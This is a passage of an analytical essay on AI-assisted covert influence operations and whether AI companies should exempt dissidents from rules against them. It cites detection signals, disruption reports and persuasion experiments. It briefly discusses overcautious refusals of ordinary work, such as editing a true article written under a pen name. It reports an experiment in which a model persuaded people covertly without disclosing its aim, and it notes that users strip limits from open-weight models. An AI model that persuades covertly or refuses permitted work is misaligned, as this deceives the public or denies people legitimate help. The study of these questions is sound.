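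| At least 75% of posts came from X's website and not its phone app | A team at dedicated computers | A phone that police might search is a bad place for a political account |
| 30 of 53 profile pictures hid all or part of the face | Invented people | Real people hide their faces too |
| Accounts opened in 2023 published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025 | Central planning | Frightened people may stay silent until a crisis |

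Fear might explain why one woman in Tehran said nothing for eighteen months, but it doesn't explain why fifty strangers started speaking in the same month. Taken together, the signs can show that accounts are working together and that their owners are probably fictional, but not who invented the owners or why. The twelve activists would produce many of the same signs if they took turns with one persona, and nearly all of them if they ran two hundred personas.

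Coordination is a poor way to distinguish activists from impostors because both need it, whether to agree on a strike date or to deliver a contracted campaign on schedule. Citizen Lab's case for Israeli involvement relied on how the posts related to things outside the network, above all the air raid. Such evidence appears when operators are careless or their work is tied to a military operation. There would be much less of it if a ministry patiently posted weekly praise of its president.

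Disclosing the use of AI does not solve the problem either. An account called TelAviv_Tehran openly used an AI-generated reporter named Sarina to mock Iran's leaders. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with medium confidence that the account was at least partly coordinating with PRISONBREAK. Of the 83 accounts they examined that had reposted one of its videos, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Sarina was labelled as honestly as the Venezuelan journalists' presenters, but viewers could not learn from the label who was behind her or how many people really liked the videos.

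### What an AI company can see

An AI company has some advantages over Citizen Lab, which had to work without platforms' account records. The company usually has its own customers' payment details, phone numbers and rough locations. It can also read what they type, and operators are often indiscreet, as the Chinese user was with the status reports.

If the makers of the Evin video used a company's online tool, that company should have a record of when they requested it. A request at ten in the morning, more than an hour before the first bomb, would be close to proof that they knew about the bombing in advance. A request at 11:40 would remove the main reason to suspect Israel. If they used an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a record of the request.

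Most of a company's other signals are less helpful, because an employee of the Iranian security services could arrange a VPN, a foreign phone number and a relative abroad to pay the bill as easily as a dissident could. Persuasive personal details are even easier to fake, since someone who can use an AI model to invent two hundred citizens can also use it to invent a dissident with a frightening story about the police.

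A company sometimes finds proof that a customer works for a government, such as an official report or a contract. It can hardly ever prove that a customer does not, because a careful agent leaves no more evidence of government ties than a genuine exile does. This favours heavier penalties for states over an exemption for dissidents, because penalties can wait for proof, while an exemption would need evidence of independence before the campaign began.

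### Three hundred applicants

Even a fairly good review could fail if the exemption attracted enough impostors. Suppose that 300 customers claim to be dissidents and that 200 are telling the truth. Reviewers clear 80% of the genuine applicants and, by mistake, 20% of the false ones:

- 200 × 0.80 = 160 genuine applicants cleared
- 100 × 0.20 = 20 false applicants cleared
- 160 ÷ 180 = 89% of those cleared are genuine

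Now suppose that word gets around and 900 more false applicants arrive. The reviewers are exactly as good as before:

- 200 × 0.80 = 160 genuine applicants cleared
- 1,000 × 0.20 = 200 false applicants cleared
- 160 ÷ 360 = 44% of those cleared are genuine

Most of the people who benefit from the exemption are now impostors. More accurate reviewers would help: if they cleared only 5% of the false applicants, 50 impostors would get through and 76% of those cleared would be genuine. To bring that share back to 89%, reviewers would have to clear only 2% of false applicants, a tenth of the original error rate, without rejecting any more real dissidents. Stricter checks would probably reject more of them, though, because the people with the least paperwork are often the ones in hiding.

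The assumption of 900 extra claims is the most doubtful. No company has offered such an exemption, so nobody knows how many impostors it would attract. A government with its own models may not bother to apply. But the Emirati operator's front organisation and false UN witnesses surely took more effort than an application would. Influence-for-hire companies would have a commercial reason to keep applying until they learned which stories worked.

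Counting applicants also understates the damage, because impostors may use the exemption far more. In the first example, where 20 false applicants are cleared, suppose each genuine dissident publishes 10 messages a month and each impostor publishes 1,000. The dissidents produce 1,600 messages and the impostors 20,000, so 93% of the output comes from the 11% who lied. A limit of 20 messages a month each would reduce the impostors' total to 400. That limit would barely affect someone publishing the truth under another name, but it would prevent someone from simulating a popular movement.

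The harm from each error depends on what the exemption permits. If it only lets a cleared group use an artificial presenter without a label, a wrongly cleared ministry can pass off its newsreader as a real person. If it also permits invented citizens, the ministry can fake public opinion. An 89% success rate might be tolerable in the first case. In the second, 20 fake movements could do a lot of harm, and the 160 genuine groups would also be misleading their readers.

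### Vouching and the danger of a list

A company could leave the review to human rights groups that already know the applicants. A group that has worked with a dissident for years can check her story with former colleagues, lawyers and relatives, whom an AI company could not safely approach. It might catch impostors who would get past a written application, and it would have reason to check carefully because its own reputation would be at stake. Anthropic's verification programme for security researchers is a rough model, although researchers can prove who employs them without risking arrest.

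The weakness of this arrangement is that the rights group would hold the names the police want. Such a list would be dangerous even without any record of what the applicants had written. In the example, all 200 genuine dissidents would have to identify themselves to the reviewers, and the 40 who were turned down would have taken that risk without any benefit.

Thieves or infiltrators could obtain such a list, and so could officials who asked for it. Chinese operators have already forged American court documents to try to get content taken down, and a similar forgery might persuade an administrator to hand over the names. The company also couldn't assume that the rights group was real, because the Emirati operator used the name of a Sudanese rights group. A group with staff or relatives in the repressive country might also come under pressure that it couldn't admit to.

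Splitting the information would reduce the danger. The rights group could check a dissident and give her a code that proves only that the group has vouched for someone. The company would see the code and her account but not her name, and the group would know her name but not her account. If the group then destroyed its notes, a later raid would find little, but the group could not check her again, help with an appeal or warn her if someone else got the code. The company would also still have her conversations, which might identify her.

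Another way is to have a publicly known person or organisation apply. CONNECTAS, which led the Venezuelan project, is a known organisation outside the country and could have applied for an exception in its own name without listing any reporters. Nadine Wahab did much the same for the Khaled Said page. The twelve activists could try this too, with the members who live abroad signing the application and taking responsibility for what the group published, and those at home left unnamed. But the company would have to take the exiles' word for who the unnamed members were, and a government that set up a front organisation in Geneva could ask for the same trust.

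## Whether covert influence helps dissidents, and what refusal changes

An exemption for dissidents would be hard to run, but it might be worthwhile if covert campaigns gave them something they couldn't get any other way. That depends on whether such campaigns work and on what dissidents lose when an AI model refuses to help with one. Most of the evidence comes from operations by governments and contractors, which have far more money and staff than the twelve activists.

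### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely find out whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, so they often measure how far it spread. OpenAI uses a scale with six categories, which Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020):

1. The campaign stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
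4. Mainstream media outside the social platforms repeat it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) points out that analysts can apply the scale's categories quickly because they don't have to measure changes in the audience's behaviour. The scale therefore measures reach rather than persuasion. The last category is odd because a network that nobody reads could qualify just by calling for violence.

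*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but works less well for others. For example, according to its operator, the Chinese operation against Hui Bo relied on false complaints, which don't need an audience.

OpenAI's ratings have risen since its first report on covert influence operations in May 2024:

| Operation | Reported | Category | How far it got |
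|---|---|---|---|
| Two Russian operations, one Chinese, one Iranian and one by an Israeli company | May 2024 | 2 or lower | Several platforms, no substantial audience |
| Chinese accounts that criticised US tariffs | June 2026 | 1 | Little or no engagement |
| The International Burke Institute, a Russian front | August 2026 | Low 3 | Few views for most posts |
| Iranian operators' social media comments | October 2026 | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
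| The same Iranian operators' articles | October 2026 | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| A Russian operation in Latin America | October 2026 | 5 | A public response from a politician |

In 2024 OpenAI concluded that distribution was the operators' main difficulty. They could produce more text with fewer mistakes, but they still had to get people to read it. Some carelessly published the model's refusal messages on their websites and social media accounts.

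Ratings can also be too high. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. Researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

### What the Category 5 rating rests on

The Russian operation got its rating mainly because of one story. The operators say that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for leading an independence movement, but many Poles revile him because that movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

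According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera. That response made this the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

Other parts of the operation also attracted notice. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. A fact-checker in Ecuador examined a false video about Ecuadorians being recruited to fight for Ukraine.

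The operation reached a politician, journalists and at least one government, but it is unclear whether it persuaded anybody. The Polish politician may well have disliked Bandera already, and the travel ban was only suggested. Covert influence may most reliably benefit the operators who report on it to their superiors. OpenAI found that the operators in this case took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

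The rise from 2 to 5 also doesn't show that AI made these campaigns much more powerful. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators use ChatGPT to create campaign content, because they mainly used it to write internal reports. A forged email to a school would have worked equally well in 2010, before ChatGPT existed.

The twelve activists could learn more from the Iranian operation, because the same people tried two methods. Their long articles, written under seven invented bylines, reached Category 4, while their batches of comments reached only Category 2. According to Antoniuk, one outlet that published the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. This is not a controlled comparison, and the articles often drew few reactions. But among the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed, those that got into real media also tended to reach further than those that relied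 on fake accounts.

Dissidents can use that route without inventing a journalist. An editor who knows that a false byline protects someone in danger can publish the article and tell readers why the name is false. The comments are closer to two hundred invented citizens, and they were the part that hardly anyone noticed.

The Peruvian trick resembles the forged ministry memo, which an AI would refuse to write under every position discussed so far. It would also be much crueller in a dictatorship, where a teacher might go to prison for obeying a forged order to hold an event about a banned politician.

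### American personas with few followers

A powerful sponsor doesn't guarantee an audience. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined the pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed that summer. It found a series of campaigns that ran for almost five years on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and five other platforms, including one group of accounts that targeted Iran.

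Fewer than one in five of the fake accounts had more than 1,000 followers, according to SC Magazine's *Report details social media takedown of pro-Western influence campaign*. The great majority of the posts the researchers reviewed got no more than a handful of likes or retweets. At least 60,000 active Twitter accounts engaged with one or more of the fake accounts over five years, which averages about a thousand a month, and a single like was probably enough to count as engagement.

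The Pentagon seems to have concluded that it should buy the audience it couldn't attract. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes later campaigns that bought advertisements and reached millions of people. The advertisements provoked real reactions, including corrections that X's users attached to them and requests for X's chatbot, Grok, to check them. Small opposition groups usually can't afford to buy an audience this way.

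### What persuasion experiments measure

In experiments on AI persuasion, researchers recruit the audience, so the results don't show whether a campaign could reach people on its own. The results can therefore look alarming compared with the record of actual campaigns.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after talking to a model trying to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, further than reading a fixed message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points on average and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained, or roughly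 4 points.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended this work from opinions to behaviour and also found sizeable effects. That makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted.

A field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to covert influence. A model tried to change people's minds about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, without telling them it was doing so. The researchers chose this subject partly because ordinary conversation would offer many openings for it. After eight weeks, they estimated a change of 1 percentage point in how people would vote (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) in a sample of 2,566. In a more conventional test with 1,406 people,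 a single conversation openly about basic income produced an estimated change of 21 points.

The experiment doesn't show that honesty is 21 times as persuasive as stealth, because the open conversation was entirely about basic income, whereas in the hidden campaign the model had to wait for a suitable moment to raise it. The model hid its purpose but didn't pose as a fellow citizen, so the result is weak evidence about sockpuppets. It does suggest that persuasion in a survey is a poor guide to persuasion when people are busy with something else.

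A small effect could still matter to someone with an enormous audience. If a government controlled a chatbot with ten million users and really could shift 1% of them, it would gain 100,000 supporters. Suppose instead that the activists' invented citizens appear before 10,000 people, that 1% of those people stop to talk, and that each conversation works as well as the open one in the experiment:

- 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 conversations
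- 100 × 0.21 = 21 new supporters
- 21 × 0.40 = about 8 after a month, if the effect fades as it did in the British study

These are generous assumptions for a campaign by strangers, and persuading eight more people to favour a strike may not get any of them to join it. Preference falsification limits the gain further, because workers who already secretly favour the strike need confidence that others will join, rather than a better argument. None of these three experiments tested whether invented crowds give workers that confidence.

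The experiments and OpenAI's ratings also don't isolate the effect of a covert campaign by dissidents. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would need to know about the campaign while it was still secret, and compare places it had reached with similar places it had not, in a country where people are afraid to answer surveys. People who believe that invented supporters can or can't start an uprising may be right, but they are relying on theory.

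### What exposure costs a movement

Covert campaigns can also damage the cause they support, even if they reach few people. When OpenAI exposed the Chinese accounts that had criticised data centres, Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for the company, told CyberScoop that they looked like a foreign operation "jumping onto the bandwagon" of a genuine domestic debate. A less careful company or politician could easily have used the same findings to dismiss the whole debate as foreign propaganda.

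An authoritarian government has an incentive to use the exposure of some fake accounts to discredit real ones. Suppose that 1,000 accounts support the activists' strike, and the activists invented 200 of them. If investigators expose those 200, the government can truthfully announce that a fifth of the accounts are fake, then falsely claim that the other 800 are foreign bots. A real supporter could disprove this by giving her name, but then the police could identify her. If she stayed anonymous, the activists' use of fake accounts would make people more likely to believe that hers was fake too.

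Governments make such accusations even against movements that never invent supporters, and they can manufacture the evidence. Somebody in Iran may have been doing this in 2021 by running fake supporters of the exiled MEK. In a country where state media call every critic a foreign agent, one more accusation may change few minds.

The harm is probably greater among outsiders who try to be fair. A foreign journalist who has quoted an invented striking worker will be slower to quote a real one, and a rights group that has vouched for the activists will have to explain why it did. After PRISONBREAK, a real resident of Tehran who posts a video of a protest has to persuade people that it isn't another fabrication. The size of this harm is uncertain, but some of it falls on people who never agreed to the deception.

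### Gene Sharp on secrecy

The American political scientist Gene Sharp, whose writings have influenced many nonviolent movements, thought that even ordinary secrecy could harm them. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993), he argued that secrecy comes from fear and creates more of it, so fewer people are willing to take part. He also argued that the political police will often discover the plans anyway, and that secrecy makes members suspect one another of being informers and makes it harder to keep the movement nonviolent. He thought openness has the opposite effects and makes the movement look powerful.

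His argument applies even more strongly to invented supporters. If some of the people in an online group don't exist, the real ones will eventually notice that certain members never meet anyone and never answer questions about where they live, which is much how an informer would behave. The organisers could reassure everybody only by admitting that they had invented those members.

But openness can be fatal. Gandhi could tell the viceroy about the salt march in advance because he was already famous and expected thousands to follow him. If a dozen people announce a strike under a dictatorship, they mostly help the police identify them. Ahmed Hassan Bassyouni used his real name to publish advice about joining the Egyptian army and was sentenced to prison for it.

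Sharp accepted part of this, as he thought some kinds of resistance did require secrecy, including editing and distributing underground publications, making illegal radio broadcasts and gathering intelligence about the regime. He wanted people who understood both nonviolent struggle and the government's surveillance methods to judge each situation. His exceptions cover the article under a pen name and probably the artificial presenter. They protect the people doing the work without requiring anyone to exaggerate how many there are.

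### What a state loses when a model refuses

Refusing to help a government's propagandists may not stop them. The Chinese police operation against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT declined to plan it. Officials can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. Switching should be easy, because short political comments don't require the best model.

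Even so, many operators keep returning to American services. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise using Chinese open-weight models on local machines, yet both Chinese groups in that report had chosen ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't determine why. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes an investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenaries' operations. Politology had access to Russian state money and could presumably have used a free model, so its staff must have thought the American ones were better or more convenient.

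Better language is one possible reason. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write English that real outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for such an operation a few years earlier. A refusal removes some of that advantage, at least until an open-weight model can write equally well.

Operators can also switch between companies, so if only one company refuses, they may move to another. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an operation Anthropic had exposed had links to the same actor as one OpenAI had stopped the year before.

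The larger benefit may come from what the companies learn. The Russians in Latin America exposed themselves by asking ChatGPT to write their reports, a shortcut that Linvill thought helped get them caught. If they had used a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no conversations to examine. Strict refusals could therefore drive careful operators to local models, leaving companies able to observe only the careless ones. But a company can't reasonably keep writing propaganda just to watch the propagandists, and the Russian and Chinese cases suggest that operators reveal a lot through office work that there is no reason to refuse.

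### What dissidents can use instead

Dissidents can download the same open-weight models as a government ministry. Small ones cost nothing and run on a good laptop, which would be enough to polish an article or translate a leaflet. The most capable models need much more expensive hardware and someone to install and maintain them. A ministry can hire that person, while a small group of activists may have to find someone they trust among their own members.

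Some activists would choose a local model even if ChatGPT never refused them anything. The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, warned activists in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025) to assume that a public AI service can collect whatever they type and potentially link it to them. It said the only truly secure options were to leave out sensitive information or to use a model that runs locally or protects privacy. Even with a local model, the police may seize the computer with the drafts still on it.

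The foundation told activists to avoid personal details that could identify them, so the most careful dissidents would never tell an AI company that they were dissidents. An exemption that depended on users saying they were dissidents would therefore mainly help people who were less careful or who were lying.

Governments can make substitutes harder to get. China's internet regulator had Maple AI, an encrypted chatbot, removed from Apple's Chinese app store, citing its potential for "social mobilization". The foundation also reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. That restriction would hinder a dissident who wanted help with an article for the anniversary far more than it would a propaganda office. Skilled users can sometimes remove such limits from an open-weight model, which again favours whoever has more technical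 staff.

Refusal probably hurts dissidents more than it hurts states, even when the same rule applies to both. How much that matters depends on the request. If a model won't edit a true article because the author uses a pen name, a frightened writer loses useful help and the public gains nothing. Activists lose less when a model refuses to invent two hundred citizens for them, because there is little evidence that the tactic helps and it could land their own supporters in prison.

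### What activists use AI for

The Human Rights Foundation describes mostly routine uses of AI. At the 2025 Oslo Freedom Forum, an annual gathering of dissidents and their supporters, it ran AI workshops and office hours that were often so full that people had to stand. Activists were interested in getting more done with small staffs and in "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. The newsletter also covers several tools for using AI privately, including one that lets people pay for a model anonymously.

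None of these uses requires deceiving the public. The privacy tools hide a user's identity from an AI company or a government. The Venezuelan presenters hid reporters from the police, but they told viewers what they were doing.

A reasonable guess is that at least nine in ten of an activist group's requests to an AI model involve no deception of the public, and that most of the rest involve only hiding a name. Translation, research, fundraising letters and website repairs take up a lot of any small organisation's time. The guess could be wrong, since a human rights foundation is unlikely to publicise its activists' use of fake accounts, and the Iranian exiles whom Anthropic banned had used Claude for impersonation and profiling on a large scale. AI companies could make a better estimate from their own records, although dissidents might not want them to examine those records.

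Rules unrelated to influence operations may be a bigger obstacle to this everyday work. The same newsletter objected to OpenAI's plan to require government-issued identification from users who wanted its latest models through its API. Some users also reported facial scans. The foundation feared that authoritarian governments would ask for the data. An activist doesn't need to invent supporters to get a translation, but having to show her passport may deter her from using the model.
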